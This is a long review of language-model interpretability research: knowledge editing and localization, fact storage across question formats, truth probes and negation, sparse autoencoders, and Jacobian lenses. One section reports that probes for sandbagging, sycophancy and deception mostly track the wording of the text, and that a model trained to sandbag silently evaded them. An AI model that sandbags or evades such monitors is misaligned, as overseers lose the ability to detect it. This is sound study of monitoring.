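### How an edit can work in the wrong place

Hase and colleagues suggest that an edit in one layer can override information that other layers add to the residual stream. They write, "Many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do." A rank-one edit works only if the layer's activations distinguish the subject from other subjects and later layers respond to the vector the edit adds. Many layers probably meet both conditions, whether or not they helped produce the old answer.

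Makelov and colleagues work out a version of this mathematically. Suppose an MLP layer has two neurons, and the first has no effect on the layer's output. The first neuron is 1 for the Colosseum and 0 for the Eiffel Tower. The second is 0 for both, but raising it would make the model answer "Rome". The layer therefore does not contribute to the difference between the model's answers for the two landmarks. Patching only the direction (1, 1)/√2 from the Colosseum prompt into the Eiffel Tower prompt changes the activations from (0, 0) to (0.5, 0.5). The second neuron, which was inactive for both prompts, now pushes the model towards "Rome", even though the prompts differed only in the first neuron.

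Patching both neurons in full would give (1, 0) and leave the output unchanged, which reveals the problem. Makelov and colleagues found the same pattern with real factual prompts. Patching a learned direction in an MLP layer often changed the answer, but patching the layer's whole activation had almost no effect. They also showed that in many middle layers of GPT-2 XL, a ROME edit is roughly equivalent to an intervention along one direction of this kind. In a separate task about the order of names, they found an effective direction even after replacing the layer's weights with random numbers.

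An MLP layer can have many such directions. In the small GPT-2 model used for the names task, the output matrix maps 3,072 neurons to 768 numbers, so at least three-quarters of the dimensions of neuron activity have no effect on the layer's output.

Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, found a similar problem with truthfulness, a broader behaviour. An earlier method had selected the 16 of a model's 1,024 attention heads whose activations best allowed classifiers to separate true from false answers. Adding a simple correction at those heads made the model more truthful, while the same procedure at 16 random heads usually did little. When Wang and Veitch instead used training to find the best possible correction for each set, the random heads often did just as well, and both sets nearly matched finetuning across all the heads. They then tried 24 heads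 one at a time and found five that each worked as well on their own. Truthfulness is not a single fact, so the result does not transfer directly to editing facts, but it shows that a very small, very effective edit can work equally well at several locations.

Hase and colleagues still credit tracing with revealing the role of the last token of the subject's name. They argue that tracing finds where activations carry a fact, while editing finds where an intervention can change the answer. Hochman and colleagues suggest that the redundant paths they found may explain the mismatch between the two.

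*Mechanistic Unlearning* (2024) instead argues that edits are less robust when researchers choose components by their effect on the output. Such methods tend to select components that extract an answer late in the computation, rather than those that look up the subject's attributes. In the paper's experiments, edits guided by causal tracing changed a larger share of the extraction weights than of the lookup weights. But the researchers had identified the lookup weights themselves, so this comparison does not test whether they did so correctly.

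### The same fact in six question formats

A more direct way to test whether a fact is stored in one place is to check whether different questions about it depend on the same parts of the model. Elhelo, Globerson and Geva (2026) did this in *LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases*, first by tracking when facts appear during training and then by disabling parts of trained models.

The study used 230 facts, 46 for each of five relations: capitals, official languages, the countries of landmarks, the cities of company headquarters, and musicians' instruments. It tested each fact in six formats: completing a sentence, filling in a blank, answering an open question, choosing the right answer from four, choosing the wrong answer from two, and judging a statement true or false. Each format had ten wordings. The study repeated the tests at 105 checkpoints of OLMo-3-7B, from early training to the finished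 version.

A fact counted as present in a format once the average probability of the correct answer, rescaled so that guessing scored zero, exceeded 0.6. The model counted as competent in a format once at least a quarter of the facts were present. If all formats read the same record, a fact that is present in one should be present in any other in which the model is competent:

E(f, t) ≤ max(E(f, other), E(t))

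Here E(f, t) is the checkpoint at which fact f appears in format t, E(f, other) is the first checkpoint at which it appears in any other format, and E(t) is the checkpoint at which the model becomes competent in format t. Suppose the model can already answer multiple-choice questions at checkpoint 15 and first answers an open question about France's capital at checkpoint 20. It should then be able to pick Paris from a list by checkpoint 20.

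Elhelo and colleagues left out pairs of fact and format that could not test the prediction, such as a fact paired with the format in which it first appeared. The prediction failed for 47.9 per cent of the remaining 1,031 pairs, and for 50.3 per cent of 1,074 pairs in the larger OLMo-3.1-32B. Changing the threshold barely affected the failure rate for the smaller model, but at a threshold of 0.8 the rate for the larger model fell to 33.5 per cent.

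The model generally failed less often on facts that it could already produce in a sentence, a blank or an open answer. These facts appeared on time in 40 to 90 per cent of cases, excluding cases where the second format was a true-or-false question. Facts that it could only pick out in one of the two multiple-choice formats appeared on time in 3 to 42 per cent of cases.

Some of this could happen even if the model kept a single record of each fact. Picking Paris from four cities takes less knowledge than producing it unprompted, so a link that strengthens gradually could be strong enough for multiple choice long before it is strong enough for completion. Elhelo and colleagues therefore also ran a test without a threshold. They modelled the logarithm of the answer's probability as the sum of two terms, one for how well the model knows the fact and one for how hard the format is. They argue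 that these two terms should be enough if the formats share a record. They rejected this additive model at every checkpoint, and in the finished 7B model, particular combinations of fact and format explained 23 per cent of the variation.

This is good evidence against the simplest version of a shared record, but weaker evidence against other versions. The two terms would also fail to add up neatly if the formats shared one stored strength but each converted it to a probability along a differently shaped curve.

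### Masks for one fact in one format

In the second stage, Elhelo and colleagues looked for parts of a model that matter for one fact in one format and for nothing else. They used fully trained models, OLMo-2 and Gemma 2, and tested only facts that the models recalled well in every format. In some tests, they replaced sentence completion with questions that chained two facts.

For each pair they trained a mask, a set of switches that selects some of the model's MLP neurons and attention heads. The model's own weights stayed fixed. Training minimised the sum

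L = L_nec + L_suff + L_spec + 10 × L_spar

The last term, for sparsity, keeps the selection small. The other three express the criteria that the selected parts should meet:

- **Necessity:** setting the selected parts to zero should reduce the model to guessing on the target pair.
- **Sufficiency:** the experimenters replace the subject, such as "France", with meaningless letters. Copying the selected parts' activations from the normal run into this one should bring the right answer back.
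- **Specificity:** neither intervention should affect the same fact in other formats or other facts in the same format.

For the multiple-choice and true-or-false formats, the necessity term also rewards a mask for making the model choose a wrong option, so that the mask changes the answer instead of just breaking the model's ability to handle the format. The researchers tested each mask on wordings and other facts that they had not used to train it.

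Their main example covers the official languages of 22 countries in OLMo-2-7B:

| Intervention on the selected parts | Effect on the target pair | Effect on other pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Set them to zero | accuracy fell by 29 to 89% | accuracy changed by at most 8% |
| Copy their activations into the prompt without the country | recovered 69 to 102% of the lost accuracy | little recovery |

The ranges cover different formats, and in the format with the 29 per cent fall, the model still gave most of the answers. The pattern was similar for the other relations and models. In Gemma-2-27B, which was tested on two relations, removal cut accuracy on the target pairs by 10 to 93 per cent and changed accuracy on the other pairs by at most 2 per cent.

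Elhelo and colleagues at first prevented the masks for one fact from sharing any parts. When they dropped this rule, the masks still hardly overlapped. On average, two masks for the same fact shared 5 per cent of the neurons that either one selected. Random selections from the same layers shared 0.4 per cent, so the masks may have a small core of neurons in common.

### Storage or access routes?

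A mask could select either a stored copy of the fact or part of the route between a shared record and the answer, so the model may not store France's official language separately for each format.

Elhelo and colleagues argue against the idea that a model keeps one shared record of each fact and has a separate readout for each format. If it did, disabling a format's readout should harm every fact in that format, and disabling a fact's record should harm that fact in every format. They saw neither effect, so the selected parts must depend on both the fact and the format. They also argue that any readout this specific already encodes which fact it is for, so their conclusion does not depend on whether the parts store the fact or read it out.

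This rules out a general-purpose readout, but not every kind of route. For example, a neuron could respond only to France in multiple-choice questions and let through information about the country's language. It would identify the fact without containing "French". Disabling it would harm only that pair, even if the link to "French" were stored in weights that all the formats use.

The specificity term also makes it hard for the search to find shared storage. It penalises any mask that includes parts needed by other formats, so the masks would avoid a shared record even if one existed. The sufficiency test does not settle whether storage is shared either, because it copies activations, which may carry information from other weights. Elhelo and colleagues acknowledge that a mask need not contain the whole fact and that they did not count how many different sets of parts could support the same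 pair.

The masks are therefore best read as evidence that the path from a question to an answer contains parts specific to both the fact and the format. These parts may store the fact, provide access to it, or both. Given Wang and Veitch's results, it would be useful to test whether masks trained to select only from a random subset of neurons and heads do just as well.

### Back to the database

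Changing one row of a database changes only that fact. Language models allow similarly isolated changes for some questions but not others. Elhelo and colleagues scored how cleanly they could remove each pair, where 0 would mean complete removal with no effect on anything else. Removal was less clean for multiple-choice and true-or-false formats, which averaged 0.21, than for formats in which the model produces the answer itself, which averaged 0.11.

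Correct answers to differently worded questions about a fact don't prove that a language model retrieves them all from one record, as a database does when it reads the same row each time. The mask experiments used only facts that the models answered well in every format, and the formats still depended partly on different neurons and heads.

It is hard to guarantee that a fact has been completely deleted from a language model. Elhelo and colleagues disabled the parts of Gemma-2-9B associated with one question format, then tested the model on the countries of landmarks. Accuracy fell by 20 to 72 per cent when the model answered directly, but by only 12 to 30 per cent when it reasoned in writing first. When they instead disabled the parts for whichever other format did the most damage, accuracy fell by at most 8 per cent for direct answers and by 11 to 31 per cent with reasoning. The model apparently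 uses parts associated with several formats when it reasons, though a longer text also gives any damage more chances to cause a mistake. Someone who deletes a fact and checks only with direct questions in one format could therefore miss that the model can still recover it by reasoning.

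## Reading concepts from activations with classifiers and sparse autoencoders

Researchers mostly use two tools to find out what a model's activations contain during an ordinary run, when nothing has been edited or disabled. An activation classifier tests for one concept that the researcher chose in advance, such as whether a statement is true. A sparse autoencoder breaks the activations into many features that nobody chose in advance, and researchers then try to work out what each one means.

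### Training and scoring a classifier

Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, trained classifiers to tell true statements from false ones using the activations of Llama 3.1 8B and three other models. Their procedure is typical:

1. Give the model 1,594 statements such as "The city of Paris is in France", half of them true, and save the residual stream at the last token of each.
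2. Set aside 478 statements for testing and use the other 1,116 for training.
3. At each layer, subtract the average training vector from every saved vector to get h. Then find the weights w that bring p = 1 / (1 + exp(−w · h)) as close as possible to 1 for true statements and 0 for false ones.

The classifier is a readout vector, with 4,096 weights in Llama 3.1 8B. That is more than the number of training statements, so the classifier could fit almost any labelling of them, even a random one. Only its score on the test statements shows whether it generalizes.

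That score is often the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that the classifier ranks a randomly chosen true statement above a randomly chosen false one. Guessing gives 0.5, a perfect classifier scores 1, and a classifier that puts every pair in the wrong order scores 0. A change of 0.01 is called one point.

### What else could produce a good score

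The classifier may have learned the task from its own training data, relying little on what the model's activations encode. Hewitt and Liang (2019) proposed checking this with a control task. They gave each word in the vocabulary a random label and trained the same kind of classifier to predict it. The language model can't have learned these random labels, so the classifier can succeed only by memorising them. Much higher accuracy on the real task than on the control task is better evidence that the activations encode the concept than high accuracy on the real task alone.

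This check matters most for complicated classifiers. *linear vs non linear probes for interpretability*, a post on the forum LessWrong, makes the general point that the more expressive a classifier is, the more its good score is evidence about the classifier rather than the model. A classifier as powerful as a language model could read the words from the first layer and work out the answer itself.

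The text may also give the answer away. Pranjal Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, proposes comparing each score with a floor, which is what a simple model can predict from the text alone, and a ceiling, which is the best score the full input allows:

share recovered = (score − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

This gives mixed results when applied to well-known findings. Earlier researchers had used classifiers to read a user's age, gender, education and social status from Llama 2's activations, with accuracies of 0.94 to 0.98. Counting short word sequences in the conversation gave accuracies of 0.92 to 0.98, so we can learn almost nothing about the model from those scores. The spelling of place names alone explained 61 per cent of the variation in map coordinates for places around the world, but classifiers on the activations recovered 63 to 77 per cent of the remaining variation.

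A low score can also mislead. Garg's third case is a small transformer trained on moves in the board game Othello. A linear classifier that labelled each square black, white or empty scored 0.74, below the floor of 0.80. A linear classifier that used the labels "mine", "theirs" and "empty" scored 0.99, against a floor of 0.81. The activations contained the state of the board, but in terms of "mine" and "theirs" rather than the black and white labels the first researchers had chosen.

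### Truth classifiers and the word "not"

Researchers have studied truth more closely than any other property in this way, partly because a classifier that reads it reliably could work as a lie detector. Azaria and Mitchell (2023) trained classifiers on true and false statements about topics such as animals, companies and scientific facts, and tested each on a topic left out of its training. The classifiers did well, which suggested they had learned something common to true statements on any subject.

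Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, repeated the experiment with LLaMA 30b, an early Meta model, and added negated statements such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". These are the accuracies over three late layers:

| Test statements | Training statements | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Scientific facts | other topics | 81–83% |
| Negated scientific facts | other topics, no negations | 37–41% |
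| Negated scientific facts | all topics, plus negated statements about companies | 53–60% |
| Companies | other topics | 72–77% |
| Negated statements about companies | other topics, no negations | 43–56% |
| Negated statements about companies | all topics, plus negated scientific facts | 57–63% |

A classifier that is right 37 per cent of the time does worse than guessing because it tends to get the answer backwards. Levinstein and Herrmann conclude that the classifiers had learned a property that coincides with truth in the training data, such as "true and contains no negation". More varied training data would rule out that property. But researchers can only label statements whose truth is settled, and those also tend to be commonly believed and easy to look up, so no set of them can fully separate truth from these other properties.

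Burns and colleagues (2022) had tried to avoid labels altogether. Their method, contrast-consistent search, takes a statement and its negation and trains a classifier to minimise

(1 − p⁺ − p⁻)² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²

where p⁺ and p⁻ are its outputs for the two. The first term makes the outputs add up to 1, and the second pushes them away from one half. They reported accuracies that were often above 80 per cent. On Levinstein and Herrmann's simpler sentences, the method reached only 50 to 57 per cent. At the last layer, the average output was 0.97 for sentences without a negation and 0.04 for sentences with one. The classifier had learned to detect the word "not", which satisfies both terms almost perfectly.

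Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024) offered an explanation for the reversed answers. In simplified form, the part of the activations related to truth is

h = τg + τπa

Here τ is 1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, while π is 1 for a plain statement and −1 for a negated one. The vector g is a general truth direction, and a is a direction whose sign depends on whether the statement is negated. The product τπ is 1 for both "Paris is in France" and "Paris is not in France", and −1 for both "Paris is in Australia" and "Paris is not in Australia". So a represents whether the city and the country are associated, rather than whether the sentence is true.

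The two directions always agree in plain statements, so a classifier trained only on those will use g + a. If g and a are at right angles, its reading of a negated statement is τ(|g|² − |a|²), which has the wrong sign whenever a is longer than g.

Poulis and colleagues found this pattern, but only in some layers. At layer 7 of Llama 3.1 8B, a accounted for about 38 per cent of the variation related to truth and g for about 10 per cent. The two shares were equal at layer 12, and g's was larger in later layers. Classifiers trained on plain statements were nearly perfect on those from layer 4, but in layers 4 to 10 their AUROC on negated statements was close to 0. By the middle layers they worked on both. The model apparently retrieves the association first and combines it with the "not" later. But this can't fully explain the earlier failures, because Levinstein and Herrmann used layers near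 the end of their model.

Other limits remain even in the best layers. A classifier trained to check how many of two cities are in France scored only 0.57 on lists of five cities, while one trained on the longer lists scored 0.82. Putting the question "Is the following correct?" before a simple factual statement made the truth direction almost perpendicular to the one found without the question. *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* (2026) reports that the more facts a small model cannot produce, the further a single direction falls behind a full classifier.

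Still, some truth classifiers detect more than wording. Pranjal Garg re-examined classifiers that Marks and Tegmark (2023) had trained on comparisons between numbers and tested on Spanish–English translations. The classifiers were right 97 per cent of the time, against 49 per cent for a model given only the text. The wording of sentences like "fifty-one is larger than forty" gives very little help in judging whether a Spanish word is translated correctly.

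### Classifiers that watch for bad behaviour

Developers would also like classifiers to flag behaviour such as deception. *Linear probes rely on textual evidence* (2026) tested classifiers on sandbagging (deliberately performing badly), sycophancy and bias. In many test sets, the system prompt or the model's written reasoning describes the behaviour. Filtering out that text lowered the classifiers' AUROC by 8 to 38 points, depending on the setting. The researchers also trained models to behave in these ways without mentioning it. Classifiers scored 0.51 on the sandbagging model, compared with 0.89 in the unfiltered test, and 0.58 on the biased model, compared with 0.74.

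A classifier can correctly pick up an incriminating sentence, but anyone reading the text could find the same sentence. The purpose of examining a model's activations is to catch what the text does not show. When the text did not reveal sandbagging, the classifier detected it no better than chance.

Studies of other behaviours found similar results. *The Illusion of Intent* reports that removing the most predictive words reduced the AUROC of classifiers for malicious requests from 1.0 to below 0.10. This is far below the 0.5 expected from guessing, so the activations still separated malicious from harmless requests, but the classifiers ranked them the wrong way round. In *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, classifiers meant to detect whether a model recognises that it is being tested mostly responded to the layout typical of benchmarks.

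A single detector for all deception also looks unlikely. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) compared 2,000 classifiers and found that the design of the system prompt explained 70.6 per cent of the differences in their performance, far more than the choice of layer or training data. The best single classifier improved on the baseline by 0.032, and matching classifiers to types of deception raised the improvement to 0.108. The researchers made those matches after seeing the results, so 0.108 is an upper limit.

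### Decodable is not the same as used

If a classifier passes all these controls, the activations contain the information in an easily readable form, but the model may still not use it. Levinstein and Herrmann compare this to predicting share prices by reversing the forecasts of an uncle who is always wrong. The reversed forecasts are accurate, but they are not his opinions, and he doesn't invest according to them. A classifier's score bears only on the first of three conditions they adopt from the philosopher Jacqueline Harding for saying that a pattern of activations represents truth. The pattern must carry information about truth, the model must use it, and it must be possible for the pattern to be wrong.

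In *Represented but misread* (2026), classifiers perfectly separated true from false negated statements in the base versions of two open models, OLMo 2 and Apertus. The researchers also measured how well the models' own answers separated them, in standard deviations. Zero means no separation, and a negative number means the wrong order. OLMo 2 scored 0.80 and Apertus −0.88, and both almost always answered "False". A classifier trained on plain statements also put the negated ones in the wrong order, as it would if it were reading the association between city and country. The base models' answers may have depended on the same association, though the researchers did not check this statement by statement. After both models were finetuned on example answers, the same kind of classifier got the order right in each.

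One way to test for use is to remove the direction. Subtracting its part of the activations,

h′ = h − [(w · h) / (w · w)] w

makes the classifier's reading zero for every prompt. If the model's answers stay the same, it did not need that direction. Elazar and colleagues (2021) called this amnesic probing. But the information may survive elsewhere, so experimenters train a new classifier on what is left, remove its direction too, and repeat. Boxo, Yoo and colleagues (2025), in *Caught in the Act*, used this procedure to look for deception and found between 20 directions in a model with 3 billion weights and nearly 100 in models with 7 and 14 billion. Removing just one of them would therefore test very little. Removing a hundred may damage unrelated features, and a fair comparison would remove the same number of random directions.

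The opposite test adds a direction, or patches it in from another run, and checks whether the answer changes as predicted. This can fail even for a feature the model uses, because the vector that best detects the feature may not be the one that best changes it. Makelov and colleagues showed that the test can also succeed with a direction the model normally ignores. The evidence is strongest when removing the information damages the answer and patching in the layer's full activations from a natural run restores the answer.

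### How a sparse autoencoder works

A classifier can only find concepts its designer thought to label, but a sparse autoencoder needs no labels. It learns a large dictionary of directions such that almost any activation vector is the sum of a few of them. If the model represents features in superposition, these directions should ideally be the features.

Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, applied the method to Claude 3 Sonnet, which was then one of Anthropic's commercial models. The encoder turns an activation vector x into feature strengths, and the decoder uses those strengths to rebuild x:

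fᵢ = ReLU(eᵢ · x + bᵢ)

x̂ = c + Σᵢ fᵢdᵢ

Each feature has an encoder vector eᵢ, which decides when it is active, and a decoder direction dᵢ, which is what it adds to the reconstruction. The numbers bᵢ and the vector c are learned offsets. Training minimises the average of

|x − x̂|² + λ Σᵢ fᵢ|dᵢ|

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is the sparsity penalty, which pushes training toward having fewer features active. It includes the length of dᵢ because training could otherwise shrink the penalty by making the strengths tiny and the directions very long.

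If x consists of a single feature with strength s and a direction of length 1, the penalty shifts the strength that minimizes the loss from s to s − λ/2. The autoencoder therefore underestimates every feature and drops those weaker than λ/2. Templeton and colleagues set λ to 5, with activations scaled so that vectors in a model 4,096 numbers wide would have a length of about 64.

They trained dictionaries of about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features on the residual stream halfway through the model. On average, fewer than 300 features were active per token, and these explained at least 65 per cent of the variation in the activations. Bigger dictionaries had a larger share of unused features. In the largest, 65 per cent never became active in a sample of 10 million tokens, leaving about 12 million that did.

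### Labelling and steering features

To label a feature, researchers collect the texts that activate it most and look for what those texts have in common. One feature in Claude 3 Sonnet responded most strongly to mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge. It also responded to descriptions of the bridge in Japanese, Russian and Greek and to photographs of it, although the autoencoder was trained only on text.

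Templeton and colleagues then had another model, Claude 3 Opus, rate about 1,000 activations of this feature from 0 (irrelevant) to 3 (a clean match). Nearly all the strong activations matched the feature's label, while weak ones often came from references to other bridges or tourist attractions. These ratings test whether the concept is present when the feature is active, but not whether the feature is active whenever the concept is present, which the team found much harder to measure.

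A label can also be too narrow or too broad. Another feature was active on the misspelled variable name "rihgt" in a Python program. It also responded to bugs in other programming languages, division by zero and invalid inputs, but not to spelling mistakes in ordinary English.

Steering tests whether a feature affects the output. The experimenter sets feature i to a chosen strength s, which amounts to adding (s − fᵢ)dᵢ to the residual stream. With the bridge feature at ten times its highest natural value, the model described itself as the Golden Gate Bridge. Raising the bug feature made it report an error in correct code, and pushing it below zero made it predict the output of faulty code as if the bug weren't there. These results fit the labels well, but a feature never naturally reaches ten times its maximum, so the effects seen in steering may differ from the direction's usual effects.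 Templeton and colleagues acknowledge that they had no rigorous way to check whether their features faithfully capture the model's computations.

### How much do random dictionaries achieve?

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) first trained four current autoencoder designs on artificial activations made from 3,200 known features in 100 dimensions, with about 20 active at a time. Some features were much more common than others, as in real text. All four designs explained about 71 per cent of the variation, but three recovered only 7 to 9 per cent of the true features, almost all among the most common. The fourth, TopK, which keeps only a fixed number of the strongest features on each input, recovered 43 per cent.

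A good reconstruction therefore does not prove that an autoencoder has found the right features. However, the test is harsh in that its features interfere with each other more than they might in a real model. With 20 random features active in 100 dimensions, the typical interference on a reading is about 0.45. With 160 active features in the 2,304 dimensions of Gemma 2 2B, it would be about 0.26.

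Nobody knows the true features of a real model, so for Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3 8B the researchers compared ordinary autoencoders with deliberately handicapped ones. One version had decoder directions fixed at random values. Another could train its decoder directions, but only within a cosine similarity of 0.8 to their random starting points. A third had random encoder vectors, so that it could learn little about when each feature should be active. The main results for one layer of Gemma were:

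| Test | Fully trained | Best handicapped version |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretability: can a model predict from a feature's label which texts activate it? | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Sparse probing: how well does one feature identify a concept, such as a language? | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Causal editing: does changing features alter one fact about a city and leave others alone? | 0.72 | 0.73 |

No single handicapped version did this well on every test. The version with nearly fixed directions scored 0.73 on causal editing but 0.66 on sparse probing. The version with random directions scored 0.69 on sparse probing but only about 0.55 on causal editing. Across several layers, models and designs, full training was significantly better in 21 of 30 comparisons on sparse probing and 20 of 30 on causal editing.

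Training can also partly align the nearly fixed directions with features. A direction with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to its starting point can still have a similarity of 0.6 to almost any feature the training pulls it towards, whereas two random directions in this space typically have a similarity of about 0.02. The encoder in that version was also free to learn, and it determines when a feature is active, which the interpretability test depends on. However, when the researchers tightened the limit to 0.95, the scores fell only slightly, to 0.64 for sparse probing and 0.68 for causal editing.

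These results show that an autoencoder can score well on benchmarks without having found the model's own features. With over 70,000 directions to choose from, some will match a given concept by luck. The results don't show that trained features are meaningless or that the Golden Gate Bridge feature is an illusion. Korznikov and colleagues describe their work as a critique of evaluation methods, not a verdict on sparse autoencoders.

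In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) audited six tests from the standard benchmark collection. Two of them could give an autoencoder worse scores the longer it trained, and Chanin recommends abandoning them. On the sparse probing test in the table, two single runs have to differ by about 0.035 before the difference is reliable, so the gap between 0.69 and 0.72 is too small. A near-tie on this test is also weak evidence that two dictionaries are equally good. The interpretability test has a lower threshold of 0.016, so the small advantage of full training there is probably real.

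### Are the features unique?

If a dictionary contains the model's own features, a second autoencoder trained on the same model should learn the same ones. Paulo and Belrose (2025) found that changing only the random starting point produced substantially different features. Later work suggests that the unstable features contribute little to the reconstruction, and that groups of them cover similar parts of the space even when their individual directions differ.

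The features a sparse autoencoder learns also depend on the amount of training data. In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) compared autoencoders for Gemma 2 2B with a reference trained on 500 million tokens. After 5 million tokens, reconstruction was already close to the reference, but only 2 per cent of the features closely matched one in the reference. After 50 million tokens, the share was 29 per cent. Autoencoders with different features can therefore reconstruct the same activations about equally well, so a researcher who names a feature from one should check that it appears in others.

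In *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) give the best defence of unique features. They assume that activations are sums of at most K features and that texts combine those features in enough different ways. They prove that any smaller dictionary that reproduces the activations exactly must use at least 2K features on some text. For example, if a dictionary used one feature for "tree beside a pavement" to save space, describing a tree on its own would take a second feature meaning "no pavement".

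A further theorem predicts that small dictionaries find the most common features, and that larger ones keep those and add rarer ones. Peng and colleagues tested this on two embedding models, which turn a whole text into a single vector. In dictionaries of roughly 4,000 features, about 70 per cent of the features had a match in every larger dictionary, up to a size of 131,072. Dictionaries trained on different collections of text shared 26 to 59 per cent of their features, compared with at most 15 per cent for principal component analysis, an older method.

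This is good evidence that many common features are not accidents of training. But the proofs assume that features are single directions, which is not true of curved features such as release dates. They also apply only to dictionaries close to the best possible, and three of the four designs in Korznikov and colleagues' artificial test fell far short of that. Rare features remain the least certain, and these would often include a link between a particular person and a sport.

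## Turning activations into words

A sparse autoencoder produces directions, and researchers then have to work out what each one means. Other methods turn an activation vector directly into words. Some use the model's own output matrix to produce a ranked list of single words, while others train a second language model to write a description.

### From the logit lens to the Jacobian lens

A model gets its word scores by rescaling the last residual-stream vector and multiplying it by the unembedding matrix, W_U. In 2020 a blogger known as nostalgebraist proposed doing the same with a vector h from a middle layer:

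logit lens(h) = softmax(W_U norm(h))

Here norm is the rescaling step. Geva and colleagues used this method to find "quarterback" in GPT-J's vector for Joe Montana. The method assumes that a direction means the same thing in a middle layer as in the last one, which is roughly true in later layers but not in early ones.

Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, replaced this assumption with a measurement. Suppose an experimenter adds a small vector δ to the residual stream at layer ℓ and position t. The last layer's vector at t, or at any later position t′, then changes by approximately

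Δh_final ≈ J δ

where the matrix J, called a Jacobian, is the same kind of table that Hernandez and colleagues averaged over a few examples of one relation. Gurnee and colleagues, who work at Anthropic, averaged theirs over all pairs of positions in 1,000 passages of ordinary text, each 128 tokens long. This gives one matrix per layer, J_ℓ, and the Jacobian lens is

J-lens(h) = softmax(W_U norm(J_ℓ h))

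If J_ℓ is the identity matrix, this is the logit lens again.

The averaging matters because a Jacobian from a single prompt mixes a general tendency to say a word with how the model uses the concept in that prompt. Suppose we strengthen the basketball direction in 100 passages. In 40 of them, this raises the score of "basketball" somewhere later in the text by 1. In the only two passages about how many players a team has, it raises the score of "five" by 3. Averaged over all 100 passages, the increases are 0.4 for "basketball" and 0.06 for "five", so the lens translates the direction as "basketball", even though the effect on "five" was larger in those two passages.

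*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* shows exactly what the average preserves. That 2026 paper takes u, the readout vector for one word. In a single context, a small step δ changes the word's score by u · (Jδ), which equals (Jᵀu) · δ. Averaged over contexts, the change is (J_ℓᵀu) · δ, and for a step of fixed length this is largest when δ points along

v = J_ℓᵀu

So v, the word's J-lens vector, is the direction in which a small step raises the word's average score fastest.

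In *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper*, a researcher Anthropic invited to comment uses the example of Michael Jordan to explain why later positions matter. The model looks up "basketball" at the token "Jordan", but the word rarely comes next and often comes a few words later. The Jacobian lens counts that later effect. The reviewer notes that versions of the lens restricted to the current position did only slightly better than the logit lens.

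An older alternative, the tuned lens, also has a matrix for each layer, but it is trained to predict the model's final output, so it tends to skip intermediate steps. On a two-step question with the answer "red", the Jacobian lens showed "color", then "Mars", then "red" at successive depths, while the tuned lens showed "red" from 38 per cent of the way through the model onwards. The two approaches are still related in theory. *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts* (2026) connects the average Jacobian to the best linear readout, and for normally distributed activations the average Jacobian and a least-squares fit would be identical. Real activations evidently differ enough from a normal distribution for the two lenses to give different results.

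Gurnee and colleagues compared the three lenses on six sets of prompts that require the model to compute a known word that appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. The Jacobian lens ranked that word higher than the other two lenses did on all six sets, though its lead over the logit lens was modest on two-step facts.

### How much of an activation the lens covers

There are more J-lens vectors than dimensions, so a sum of enough of them could produce almost any activation. Gurnee and colleagues therefore define the J-space as the set of activations that can be made by adding positive amounts of a few J-lens vectors, usually no more than 25. This resembles a sparse autoencoder's reconstruction, except that the dictionary comes from the vocabulary.

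In Claude Sonnet 4.5, the main model in the study, about 25 J-lens vectors were active at a typical position in the middle layers. Together they explained at most 10 per cent more of the variation in the activations than the same number of random directions, so most of what the model computes is outside the J-space.

The experiments nevertheless suggest that this small part strongly influences what the model can report. The researchers asked the model to think of an item from one of 14 categories, such as sports, and then name it. The lens showed "Soccer" just before the model gave that answer. When the researchers swapped the Soccer and Rugby components of the activations, the model said "Rugby" instead.

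To exchange concepts s and t, they put the two J-lens vectors into the columns of a matrix V and calculated

c = V⁺h

h′ = h + V(c̃ − c)

V⁺ is the pseudoinverse of V, c holds the amounts of s and t in the activation, and c̃ is c with its two entries swapped. An activation with 3 units of soccer and 0.2 of rugby ends up with 0.2 of soccer and 3 of rugby. The part of the activation at right angles to both vectors stays the same.

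### Swapping a concept the model never writes

The same procedure can test whether the model uses an intermediate answer. For the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the lens showed "spider" in the middle layers. When the researchers replaced "spider" with "ant", the answer changed from 8 to 6. Across 50 two-step prompts, swaps produced the intended new answer 54 per cent of the time for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70 per cent for both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

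Swapping the intermediate concept worked earlier in the model than swapping the answer, by a median of about 17 per cent of the model's depth. This is what one would expect if the model used "spider" to look up the number of legs. It is evidence against the other possibility, that the spider vector contains some of the direction for "8" and swapping it changes the answer directly.

Gurnee and colleagues also ran tests to compare the J-space with the rest of the activation. They measured a direction for each concept without using the lens, by averaging activations from prompts about that concept and subtracting an average over other concepts. They then split each direction into a J-space part and a remainder, and swapped each part separately.

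| What the researchers swapped | Naming an item: new item among the five most probable words | Two-step recall: new answer most probable |
|---|---|---|
| J-lens vectors | 88% | 60% |
| J-space part of the measured direction | 59% | 61% |
| Remainder | 5% | 28% |
| Remainder, with the J-space part held at its original value | 0% | 6% |

The J-space part made up only 6 to 7 per cent of the variance of a typical direction in the naming test and about 10 to 15 per cent in the recall test. For the naming test, the researchers rescaled all the changes to the same size. This makes the comparison of directions fair but overstates how much the J-space part contributes in an ordinary run, where it is about a quarter as long as the full concept vector.

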